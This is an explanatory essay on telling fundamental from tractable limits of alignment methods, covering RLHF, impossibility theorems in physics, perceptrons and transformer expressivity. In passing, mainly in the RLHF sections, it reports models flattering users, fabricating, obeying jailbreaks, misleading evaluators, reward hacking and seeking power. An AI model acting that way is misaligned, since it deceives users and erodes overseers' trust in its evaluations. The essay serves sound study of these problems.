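# How to tell whether a limitation of an alignment method is fundamental or merely unsolved

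## What "fundamental" means when said of a training method

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, much of that effort goes into training. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant method. In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted approval. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists deployed models trained with RLHF that still leaked private information, made things up, flattered their users and obeyed prompts designed to get round their safeguards.

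Some of these failings may be tractable problems, which better practice within the same method could remove or make negligible. Others may be fundamental limitations, which nobody can fully remove without switching to a different method. The difference determines whether effort should go into improving a method or replacing it. Evidence for a fundamental limitation can come from analyses of training, long records of failed fixes, controlled experiments or the behaviour of deployed models. It can also come from an impossibility theorem, a proof that no member of a stated class of methods can meet a stated goal under stated assumptions. Such a theorem has escape conditions, which are changes to the assumptions, inputs or method that make it no longer apply.

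### How RLHF works

Casper and colleagues use the name RLHF only for methods that combine collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy. The reward model gives each response a score meant to predict human approval. The policy is the AI system being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. Training usually starts from a language model already trained on a large body of web text.

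In the first step, the developer samples two responses to a prompt $x$ and asks a person which is better. Each answer adds the prompt, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$ to a dataset. Other kinds of feedback exist, such as ratings, corrections and written comments, but pairwise comparison is the most common.

The second step turns comparisons into scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from hidden strengths: each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a score, the formula becomes

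$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 5 to both changes no prediction. To build the reward model, the developer typically takes a language model, attaches a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising

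$$L(\phi) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

The third step trains the policy $\pi$ against those scores. In the standard form, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets out, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the actual goal. As Casper and colleagues note, language models trained without the penalty often produce nonsense that scores well, which is a case of reward hacking.

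For a fixed reward model the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training reweights what the starting model would have said. A response to which the starting model gave probability zero stays at zero.

A small example from Casper and colleagues, with a story added, illustrates all three steps. A coding assistant can answer a request with a plain fix (A) or a repair of the underlying fault (B). Evaluators always see A as worth 1. They see B as worth 10 in 40% of cases and, overlooking its merit, as worth 0 in the other 60%, depending on details missing from the reward model's input. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons. Bradley–Terry fitting turns these 3-to-2 odds into a score about 0.41 higher for A than for B. If the starting model gave each kind of answer half the time, a policy trained with a penalty weight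 of $\beta = 1$ gives A 60% of the time, and one trained with $\beta = 0.1$ gives it 98% of the time. Yet B's perceived worth averages 4, compared with 1 for A, so training lowers the average perceived worth of an answer from 2.5 to 2.2 with $\beta = 1$ and to about 1.05 with $\beta = 0.1$.

Collecting a million more comparisons would make the 60% figure more precise but would not change the result. Asking for ratings on a numerical scale would reverse the result, because the averages of 4 and 1 would then be visible. A reward model can learn from ratings, so this fix is still a form of RLHF. However, people find it harder to rate a response than to pick the better of two, and their ratings are often poorly calibrated.

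### Ten fundamental limitations and thirteen tractable problems

Casper and colleagues call a challenge of RLHF fundamental if overcoming it would require "a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". Better practice may ease such a challenge without fully solving it, so developers should either avoid RLHF or compensate with other safety measures. (The paper twice prints "could be fully addressed" where its argument requires "could not"; the discussion section has it right.) In an appendix, they give a short reason for each label and concede that five of the labels are marginal.

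| Label | Challenge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | People evaluate hard tasks badly | Human intelligence is limited, and people cannot properly judge superhuman work on complex tasks |
| Fundamental | Models can mislead evaluators | Human fallibility never fully goes away, especially under optimisation pressure from the policy |
| Fundamental | Cost against quality of feedback | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort |
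| Fundamental | Richness against efficiency of feedback | Richer annotations take more effort |
| Fundamental (marginal) | A reward function is a poor fit for one person's values | Better modelling helps, but nobody can model context perfectly, and values may not fit a reward function at all |
| Fundamental | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | "Trivial": a limit of alignment itself |
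| Fundamental (marginal) | Reward models generalise wrongly, even from correct labels | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample never perfectly represents infinitely many cases, and deployment always differs from training |
| Fundamental | Optimising an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking | While the reward model is imperfect, hacking remains possible |
| Fundamental (marginal) | Policies fail in deployment, even after correct rewards | Finite samples and changed conditions, as for reward models |
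| Fundamental | Optimal agents tend to seek power | Power is a useful means for agents |
| Tractable | Finding representative, careful evaluators | Improve selection and training |
| Tractable | Evaluators with harmful biases | Improve selection and training |
| Tractable | Evaluators who poison the data | Improve selection and quality checks |
| Tractable (marginal) | Careless mistakes | They never fully stop, but better working conditions and quality checks help |
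| Tractable | Evaluators who see only part of the situation | Show them everything the policy observes |
| Tractable | Biased data collection | Improve data curation |
| Tractable | Reward models are hard to evaluate | Pay for thorough evaluations |
| Tractable | Policies are hard to optimise | Improve reinforcement learning |
| Tractable (marginal) | Adversaries can exploit policies | Certified robustness has been out of reach in practice, but robust optimisation helps |
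| Tractable | Biases from the pretrained model | Improve base models |
| Tractable | Outputs lose variety (mode collapse) | Use training that matches a target distribution |
| Tractable | Training reward model and policy together shifts the data | Synchronise learning, or use other strategies |
| Tractable | Efficiency against overfitting by the policy | Improve training methods |

The ten fundamental entries rest on different grounds. Two rest on the limits of evaluators, two on the cost of feedback, two on the reward function as a way of representing values, and three on the gap between a finite sample or an imperfect proxy and what it stands for. The last, power-seeking, rests on a general property of agents with goals.

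### Where the line falls

Casper and colleagues call their own distinction soft, but later papers citing it present it as stricter. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* restates their fundamental challenges as "irreducible". *Institutional AI* (2026) reads them as theoretical limits that better implementation cannot resolve, and extends them to all preference-based methods, including Constitutional AI, in which an AI model judges outputs against written principles. The original paper, by contrast, allows that better practice can ease many of the ten fundamental challenges, and its test concerns only RLHF.

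Whether a limitation is fundamental to RLHF therefore depends partly on what counts as RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the problem with defining it narrowly. As *CAPE* (2025) describes it, DPO drops the explicit reward model and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Without a separate reward model, it falls outside the three-process definition, so a developer who switches to DPO is no longer using RLHF by that definition. Yet hardly anything improves, because DPO uses the same comparisons from the same fallible people, relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, and aims for the same best policy as the third step above. The coding assistant would therefore still learn to prefer the plain fix.

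A wide boundary causes a different problem. *Institutional AI* argues that if a system is gaming its evaluators, nothing within the preference framework can tell real alignment from learned deception, because the evaluation itself is under attack. That is plausible for an evaluator who sees only the output. But Casper and colleagues also offer a fuller model of the feedback process, in which the evaluator may see more, for example through interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. An evaluator with such tools is still giving preferences, so *Institutional AI* would have to show that no such addition helps, which is a much stronger claim. Extending the argument to Constitutional AI also needs separate support, because an AI judge does not automatically share human fallibility. Casper and colleagues supply some by noting that AI feedback still depends on people, who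 write its prompts and produced its training data, and that someone must first make sure the AI judge is aligned.

A claim that a limitation is fundamental is easier to check when it names the feature that causes the failure. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), for example, attributes a limit to ordinal data, which record which response is better but not by how much. It argues that the limit remains even when developers collect such data at scale and during training. The limit would then apply to any method that learns only from rankings, whether or not it is called RLHF.

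Several of the labels also rest on the impossibility of perfection, and here the table is hard to defend as it stands. People never entirely stop making careless mistakes or being open to deception, yet the table labels the first problem tractable and the second fundamental. If imperfection alone were the test, both would be fundamental. The two cases do differ, and the appendix touches on the difference when it mentions optimisation pressure. Careless mistakes are partly random, so extra judges and spot checks reduce them, though only to a degree because evaluators often share the same blind spots. Training, however, pushes a policy towards whatever errors evaluators reward. The case for calling deception fundamental depends on that pressure and on how well evaluators can keep up with it.

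The argument from finite samples is even weaker. No finite dataset perfectly represents infinitely many possible inputs, but this is true of every system that learns from data, including those that work well enough for their users. The argument shows that some error will remain, but not how much. The paper classifies exploitable policies as tractable, yet it concedes that certified robustness "has empirically been intractable". Judging by the record of attempted fixes for problems such as adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), exploitable policies deserve the label "fundamental" more than several of the problems that the paper gives it to.

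The entry on a diverse society fits the definition worst. Casper and colleagues attribute the difficulty to alignment itself, so giving up RLHF would not help. An approximate solution may still be acceptable even if a full one is impossible. They point out that democracies also fail to satisfy everyone's conflicting preferences, yet people tend to find them more acceptable than the alternatives.

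### Taking an impossibility theorem apart

Physicists have argued for almost a century about what impossibility proofs, or no-go theorems, establish. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as a proof that a set of physically motivated assumptions conflicts with certain predictions of a theory, so at least one of the assumptions must be dropped.

The philosopher Radin Dardashti, in *No-Go Theorems* (2021), divides such a proof into parts. The first is a goal, which the theorem seems to rule out. The proof takes place within a framework, which may be pure mathematics, a particular theory or a model. It uses physical assumptions, and a mathematical structure that represents them, to derive a consequence that contradicts either the goal or some well-supported background assumption. The contradiction shows only that at least one of these parts must be given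 up. Which one to give up is a further judgement that depends on how well each is supported.

John von Neumann's 1932 proof shows how much that judgement can matter. Quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of most measurement results. Some physicists hoped that further facts, called hidden variables, fixed each individual result, much as the motions of molecules lie behind the statistical laws of gases. Von Neumann argued that this was impossible without changing quantum mechanics in essential respects. In *Homer nodded*, Mermin and Schack (2018) identify four assumptions in the proof, two about the statistics of measurements and two about how mathematical objects called operators represent physical quantities. The crucial assumption, one of the two about statistics, is that the average of a combined quantity $R+S$ equals the average of $R$ plus the average of $S$, even when no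 experiment can measure $R$ and $S$ together.

A simple case shows the contradiction. In suitable units, measuring a particle's spin along one axis always gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along a second axis at right angles to the first. In quantum mechanics, measuring the quantity that corresponds to the sum of the two always gives $+\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$. If hidden variables fix every result, each average is the one fixed value. Additivity then requires two numbers, each +1 or −1, to sum to $\pm\sqrt{2}$. They can only sum to −2, 0 or 2, so no such hidden variables exist.

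Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, found the gap in von Neumann's proof in 1935. According to Mermin and Schack, she accepted that averages add for the large collections of systems that ordinary quantum states describe, but pointed out that they need not add for smaller collections picked out by some undiscovered feature. To assume that they did was to assume that no such feature existed, which is what the proof was meant to show. Few people noticed. As late as 1963, the physicists Josef Maria Jauch and Constantin Piron called the proof a "rather decisive answer", although David Bohm had published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952.

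Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, independently made the same objection and added a counterexample. He supplemented the quantum state of a spinning particle with a hidden number between −½ and ½ that determines the result of any spin measurement. Averaging the results over that number gives exactly the quantum predictions. Measuring the sum of two spin components takes a separate experiment, with the magnet at a third angle, so its result need not equal the sum of the two individual results. Bell wrote that von Neumann's formal proof "does not justify his informal conclusion".

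The proof still has defenders. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that von Neumann claimed to exclude only those hidden-variable theories that keep the quantum way of representing physical quantities, and cites cautious wording in the 1932 book as evidence. On this reading, additivity merely defines what a sum of incompatible quantities means. Mermin and Schack answer that the other assumptions already define such sums, so additivity is a real and dubious constraint. *Hidden Variables* (2024) has since defended von Neumann again. The dispute is not about the algebra but about which theories the proof covers and which assumption is at fault. For decades, many physicists believed that the proof covered all hidden-variable theories and that none of its assumptions was at fault.

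Drawing on work by the mathematician Andrew Gleason, Bell also proved a stronger impossibility result. He showed that for all but the simplest systems, a contradiction returns even if additivity applies only to quantities that one experiment can measure together. He then found that this result assumes a measurement gives the same value whatever else is measured alongside it, so a hidden-variable theory can escape the contradiction by violating that assumption. The stronger theorem showed more about what a hidden-variable theory must be like, but it still did not rule such theories out.

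Researchers can also get round an impossibility proof by dropping an assumption that nobody stated. Dardashti's example is Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula's 1967 proof that the symmetries of space and time combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way. Work on combining them largely stopped. In the early 1970s, three groups with other aims combined them in what became supersymmetry, using a broader kind of algebra than Coleman and Mandula had tacitly assumed. Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", guides to what one might change. His examples are mostly theorems that somebody got round, so they cannot show how often an impossibility stands. He does accept that the case for impossibility grows stronger when every replacement for an assumption leads to a new contradiction or an unacceptable result.

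The choice of goal matters as much as the assumptions, because a proof that rules out a demanding goal may not rule out a weaker one. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, adds that what a theorem excludes depends partly on the context of inquiry. For example, Bell's theorem bears on whether a certain kind of classical theory could replace quantum mechanics. Whether an ordinary computer could reproduce the same predictions is a separate, practical question.

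The coding assistant example can be broken down in the same way. The goal is a policy with the highest average worth. The framework is learning from comparisons, the mathematical structure is the Bradley–Terry model, and the main factual assumption is that evaluators miss the deeper repair's merit 60% of the time. A developer could avoid the limitation by giving up the goal and settling for answers that win most comparisons. The developer could also keep the goal and collect ratings instead of comparisons, train evaluators to notice more, or model the evaluators' oversights (if someone knows how common they are).

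Impossibility results about AI also differ in what causes them. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort them into five types:

- Deduction: a formal system cannot prove, or a program cannot decide, everything of a certain kind. Gödel's and Turing's theorems are the models.
- Indistinguishability: different underlying facts produce the same data, so no amount of data tells them apart.
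- Induction: many rules fit a finite body of experience, and the data alone do not pick one.
- Trade-offs: several desirable properties cannot all hold in full at once.
- Intractability: a solution exists, but finding it takes more time or memory than anyone has.

The type gives a first hint of what might help. More data of the same kind can narrow a problem of induction but not one of indistinguishability, which requires a different kind. The survey marks several of its entries as unproved, including Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It also finds that some theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. It concludes that the deductive results rule out guarantees of 100% security, which leaves open how much security short of that is possible.

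### Five questions to ask of any claimed limit

1. Which methods does the claim cover? A proof about the perceptron, an early neural network, need not hold for networks with more layers. A claim about "RLHF" may cover too little, since DPO escapes the name and keeps the failings, or too much, if it takes in evaluators with tools that the argument never considered.

2. Do its assumptions hold of real systems? Additivity was true of quantum averages and unfounded for the hypothetical states to which von Neumann applied it. An assumption about human judges or trained models can fail in the same way, by being right about the familiar cases and wrong about the ones in dispute.

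3. Does the claim rule out perfection or adequacy, and in the worst case or the typical one? That some error must remain says little about a system whose users can tolerate a few errors. It says far more where an adversary, or the policy itself, will seek out the errors that are left.

4. Does the failure shrink with more data, compute or supervision? In the coding example, extra comparisons do nothing, while more attentive evaluators cure the problem. How fast a failure shrinks matters too, because one that never quite reaches zero may still become negligible, or may shrink so slowly that no budget suffices.

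5. What change gets around it, and at what cost? Moving from comparisons to ratings costs effort and introduces errors of calibration. Other escapes may need experts instead of crowd workers, access to a model's internal workings, or a less ambitious goal. If the cheapest escape costs more than developers will pay, the limit binds them in practice, whatever the theorem allows.

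## Proofs about what a model can represent: the perceptron

A machine that learns by adjusting numbers can learn a function only if some setting of those numbers computes it. If no setting does, more data, longer training and better training algorithms will not help. The best-known proofs of such a limit concern the perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that large families of these machines cannot recognise certain simple patterns. Their theorems are correct, but for nearly two decades many researchers mistakenly took them to show that neural networks in general were a dead end.

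### Adding up evidence from small tests

A perceptron classifies a figure $X$ drawn on a grid of points, each black or white. A set of simple tests $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ comes first, and each returns 1 or 0 depending on the colours of a few points. The machine then multiplies each result by a weight $\alpha_i$, adds up the products and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

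$$\psi(X) = 1 \iff \sum_i \alpha_i\,\varphi_i(X) > \theta.$$

The tests stay fixed, and learning changes only the weights and the threshold. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 inputs, 512 units that carried out tests and 8 outputs (Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that learning will eventually find suitable weights if any exist. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, asked for which patterns such weights exist and found nothing on the question in the large literature on perceptrons.

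What a perceptron can compute depends on what its tests are allowed to do. If a test could read the whole grid and apply any rule, a single test could compute the answer, so a perceptron could compute anything. Minsky and Papert therefore limited either the number of points that each test reads or the distance between those points. These limits matched the machines of the time reasonably well, since each test in the Mark 1 read at most 40 of the 400 inputs.

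### Exclusive-or in four inequalities

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that each test reads a single input, so that the unit fires when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{neither input on, no firing:} &\quad 0 \le \theta\\
\text{only the first on, firing:} &\quad w_1 > \theta\\
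\text{only the second on, firing:} &\quad w_2 > \theta\\
\text{both on, no firing:} &\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. This contradicts the last line, so no weights satisfy every line.

Adding one hidden unit $h$ between input and output removes the problem. The hidden unit fires when $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$, which happens only if both inputs are on. The output unit fires when $x_1 + x_2 - 2h > 0.5$. The totals for the four cases are then 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required.

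Minsky and Papert mainly studied how much of the input a test has to read, though popular accounts often present the small result above as the book's main discovery. Most of the perceptrons they studied can compute exclusive-or, because a test that reads both inputs can replace $h$.

### Order, parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert define the order of a property as the smallest number $k$ for which some perceptron can compute the property with tests that each read at most $k$ points. They worked out the order of many properties, including these:

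| Property of the figure | Order |
|---|---|
| More than $M$ black points | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two points | 2 |
| Exactly $M$ black points | 2 |
| A single, solid, convex shape | At most 3 |
| The outline of a complete circle | At most 4 |
| An odd number of black points (parity) | The number of points in the grid |
| All in one connected piece | No finite order: grows with the grid |
| Symmetric about some line | No finite order: grows with the grid |

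A perceptron can tell whether a figure is convex by checking three points at a time, even though convexity sounds like a property of the whole figure. A figure is not convex if the midpoint between two of its points lies outside it. The perceptron can check every pair of points this way and reject the figure if any check fails.

Parity is the opposite extreme, because at least one test must read the whole grid. Parity depends only on how many points are black, not on where they are, so a perceptron that computes parity still does so after its weights are averaged over all rearrangements of the grid. The weighted total then depends only on the number $m$ of black points. If no test reads more than $K$ points, this total is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $K$. For a grid of $n$ points, it must be on the "no" side of the threshold at $m=0$, the "yes" side at $m=1$, the "no" side at $m=2$,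 and so on up to $m=n$. A polynomial that crosses a level $n$ times has degree at least $n$, so $K$ must be at least $n$. For two points, the polynomial is the parabola $2m - m^2$, which is the hidden-unit network above in another form.

Computing parity also requires many tests and large weights. If each test checks whether all the points in some group are black, the perceptron needs a test for every possible group, and in the simplest formula the weight doubles in size with each point added to the group. On a grid of only 20 points, that means more than a million tests and a largest weight over 500,000 times the smallest.

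A short proof shows that a perceptron cannot recognize connectedness if each test reads only points within a limited distance of one another. The proof uses a figure in two pieces, so long that no test reads points at both ends. A change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. Each change alone must push the weighted total over the threshold. Since no test reads both ends, making both changes adds the two increases together, so the total is higher still and the perceptron wrongly accepts the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with figures in place of inputs. A longer proof extends the result to tests that read any fixed number of points, however scattered. Minsky and Papert report that recognizing connectedness on a 100-by-100 grid with opposite edges joined would require some tests to read many hundreds of points each.

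To explain why a growing order counts as a failure, Olazaran cites Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton's comparison with a sorting program, which would be of little use if someone had to rewrite it for every length of list. Minsky and Papert proved that an ordinary serial computer avoids this problem with connectedness. It can trace the boundaries of a figure using working memory only slightly larger than twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares, or about 27 bits for a 100-by-100 grid. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. The book's own cover showed two spiral-like patterns, one connected and one not, that readers could hardly tell apart. A machine meant to model human perception should therefore fail on such patterns too.

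### What the book proved and what readers concluded

These theorems do not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights, which were already known in 1969 to be able to compute more. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, traces this result to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. In 1943 they proved that layered networks of threshold units can compute any Boolean function, which is any rule that turns a fixed set of on-off inputs into an on-off answer.

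Minsky and Papert had themselves noted in 1967 that a two-layer machine can compute parity efficiently. The first hidden unit fires when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on. The output unit adds their signals with weights $+1, -1, +1, \dots$, so the total is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 when an even number are. With twenty inputs, twenty hidden units replace a million tests. They added that connectedness would still need an exponential number of units on such a machine.

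Researchers lacked a reliable way to train the hidden units, and on this point Minsky and Papert offer a guess in the book instead of a theorem. In a passage that Olazaran reprints, they see no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, carry over to many layers. They call it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they allow that somebody may yet find a powerful convergence theorem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The forecast was badly wrong, though Minsky and Papert labelled it as intuition and asked for it to be tested.

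Olazaran documents a widespread belief that Minsky and Papert's book had shown the whole neural network approach to be not worth pursuing. People who worked on such networks recognized that it had not. Block complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure, and Bernard Widrow, who had built networks at Stanford, recalled thinking that they had defined the perceptron narrowly enough to prove it could do nothing.

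In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) conceded part of the charge. He wrote that the book had demonstrated much less than people took from it, and had misled them by suggesting that one-layer perceptrons were central to the field. He admitted to some hostility, partly from seeing money and effort go into what he thought were misguided applications. But he blamed the sweeping interpretation on a research culture in which people wanted a single verdict on each kind of machine. By contrast, Minsky had told an interviewer in 1981, before neural networks revived, that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared and "our book put a stop to those".

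The dates suggest that Minsky claimed too much. Widrow's group had moved to signal processing by the mid-1960s. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding for neural networks in 1966 and turned to robotics. Rosenblatt carried on, but Marvin Denicoff of the US Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out. Denicoff's office could offer about $40,000 to $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency ARPA was giving other projects hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and Block's review remained his camp's main reply to the book.

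Minsky and Papert's arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so their influence began before the book was published. Olazaran also works within a school of sociology that treats technical superiority as the outcome of a controversy and never as its cause, so his method partly determines his finding that nothing in the book was intrinsically compelling. His own evidence includes a technical reason for the decline, which is that several groups had tried and failed to train multilayer networks. The book probably hastened and reinforced a decline that had already begun. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, is suitably cautious in calling it the book that "supposedly extinguished" perceptron research.

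### Backpropagation

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a training method for hidden layers that became widely used. Units in early networks jumped from off to on. A small change to a weight usually left a unit's output unchanged, so there was no slope to follow towards a better setting. Rumelhart and colleagues instead used the smooth function $\sigma$ that also appears in the Bradley–Terry model. With this function, every small change in a weight has a small effect on the final error, and calculus gives the size of that effect.

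Backpropagation computes those effects from the output backwards. For an output unit $k$ with target $t_k$ and actual output $o_k$, the error signal is

$$\delta_k = (t_k - o_k)\,o_k(1-o_k).$$

A hidden unit $j$ has no target of its own. It gets a share of the blame from each output unit that it feeds, in proportion to the connecting weight $w_{kj}$:

$$\delta_j = o_j(1-o_j)\sum_k \delta_k w_{kj}.$$

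Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of the error signal of the unit it leads to and the output of the unit it comes from. Repeating this over many examples is gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

Rosenblatt described a "back-propagating" correction procedure in 1962 but had no theory of how well it would work. Paul Werbos developed an algorithm equivalent to backpropagation in the 1970s and, by his own account, could not interest Minsky in it. NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units that learned to pronounce English text, was an early success after 1986. It reached 95% accuracy after 50,000 training cycles on 1,024 words and scored 78% on further text from the same speaker.

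The 1969 theorems still hold after backpropagation. They assume fixed tests that each read a limited part of the input, whereas a hidden layer learns its own tests and can read the whole input. Once people could train hidden layers, hardly anyone had a reason to use the machines that the theorems described. It had been known since 1943 that networks with hidden layers could represent what those machines could not. People lacked a method for training them, and Minsky and Papert had proved nothing about such a method.

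### The reply about scaling

Rumelhart and colleagues had written that their procedure found solutions "in virtually every case". In the 1988 expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, which Olazaran quotes, Minsky and Papert objected that backpropagation is only an efficient way to compute a gradient. They argued that methods that improve a score step by step had always worked on easy problems but had almost always become impractical on larger ones. In 1969 they had similarly warned against trusting small models without asking what would happen at a usable size.

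Minsky and Papert's example was parity. A network with four inputs needed 45,200 presentations to learn it, 2,825 for each of the 16 patterns. Exclusive-or, which is parity with two inputs, had taken 2,232. They asked whether 45,200 was a good result or a bad one, and said that nobody could tell without knowing why the procedure needed so many trials. The question was fair, because two extra inputs had brought a twentyfold increase, although two measurements on networks of different sizes do not establish a trend.

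The reply was wrong as a general forecast. Today's language models are multilayer networks trained by gradient descent, and they are vastly larger than anything either side had in mind. Networks with many layers were hard to train, but that difficulty belongs with the later case of vanishing gradients. The reply's remaining valid point is that a network may be able to represent a function that gradient descent will not find.

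Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is the parity of 10 particular inputs out of 100, that the inputs are random, and that the learner does not know which 10 matter. A rule that uses only nine of the right inputs is correct half the time, because the tenth flips the answer half the time. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and here there are almost none until the learner has all ten inputs, which are one of about 17 trillion possible sets. A small two-layer network can represent the answer. The data are also sufficient, because someone who suspects a parity rule can treat each example as a linear equation and solve for the right inputs after little more than 100 examples. The obstacle comes from the learning procedure, so a different procedure removes it.

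Few practical tasks give so little feedback on partial solutions. A network that recognises only some of the strokes in a handwritten digit already does better than chance, and training can improve it from there. Whether this kind of worry applies to human preferences depends on whether a model with a partly correct idea of what people want also does better than chance.

### Transformers and intermediate steps

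Similar theorems now apply to the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. A transformer turns text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a fixed number of layers, in which each position combines information from others. When it answers immediately, it goes through the same number of successive stages of computation whether the input is short or long.

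*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that such one-pass transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate is a threshold unit with equal weights, so TC⁰ describes what a fixed stack of perceptron-like layers can do. TC⁰ contains parity, but the problems believed to fall outside it include deciding whether a path links two points in a network whose links run one way, and simulating every finite automaton (a machine that reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a limited number of states). For networks of fixed depth, these results give some support to Minsky and Papert's 1988 prediction that multilayer networks would do no better than perceptrons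 on connectedness.

Unlike the perceptron theorems, these limits are conditional lower bounds, which hold only if certain classes of problem that mathematicians believe to be different really are different. They also depend on how precisely the model stores numbers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with a constant number of bits per value, one-pass transformers can only solve problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Parity is outside AC⁰, so under that assumption these transformers can't compute it, which was also a limit of the perceptron.

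The escape is to let the model write before it answers. In a chain of thought, a model generates intermediate tokens and reads them back as further input. For parity, it can write down whether the count so far is odd or even after each input. Every step is then a single exclusive-or, and the length of the text supplies the depth that the network lacks. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much power different numbers of steps add for an input of length $n$:

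| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most, problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About $n$ | Every finite automaton, but nothing that takes much more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Roughly $n^2$ steps are enough for the path problem. They proved the positive results by constructing a transformer that carries out one step of an ordinary computer program for each token it writes. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture, but the upper limits hold with or without those changes. They also warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model may take too much computation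 to be practical.

Later work is consistent with this picture and adds other ways around the limits. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report that nearly all known results for transformers without a chain of thought stay inside TC⁰, while intermediate steps let transformers go beyond it. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a reasoning task that transformers of constant depth cannot solve unless they write out their steps. Transformers can also solve it if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Other models run the same layers repeatedly without producing words. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), these looped models can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number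 of rounds.

Experiments agree with the theory, at least on tasks chosen to test it. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers*, intermediate steps greatly raised accuracy on problems that are hard to split into parallel parts, such as composing long series of permutations, and they helped shallow networks most. Training found some of these step-by-step solutions, which addresses the concern from parity that a network may be able to represent a solution that training can't find. The experiments don't show that training would find them without suitable steps to learn from.

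### From transformers to reward models

Reward models are usually transformers, so the one-pass limits apply to them too. For example, a reward model might have to judge answers about whether a change in one part of a program can affect another, which is a practical case of the path problem. If the complexity conjectures hold, a one-pass reward model must misjudge some of these answers once the programs are large enough, however many human judgements it was trained on.

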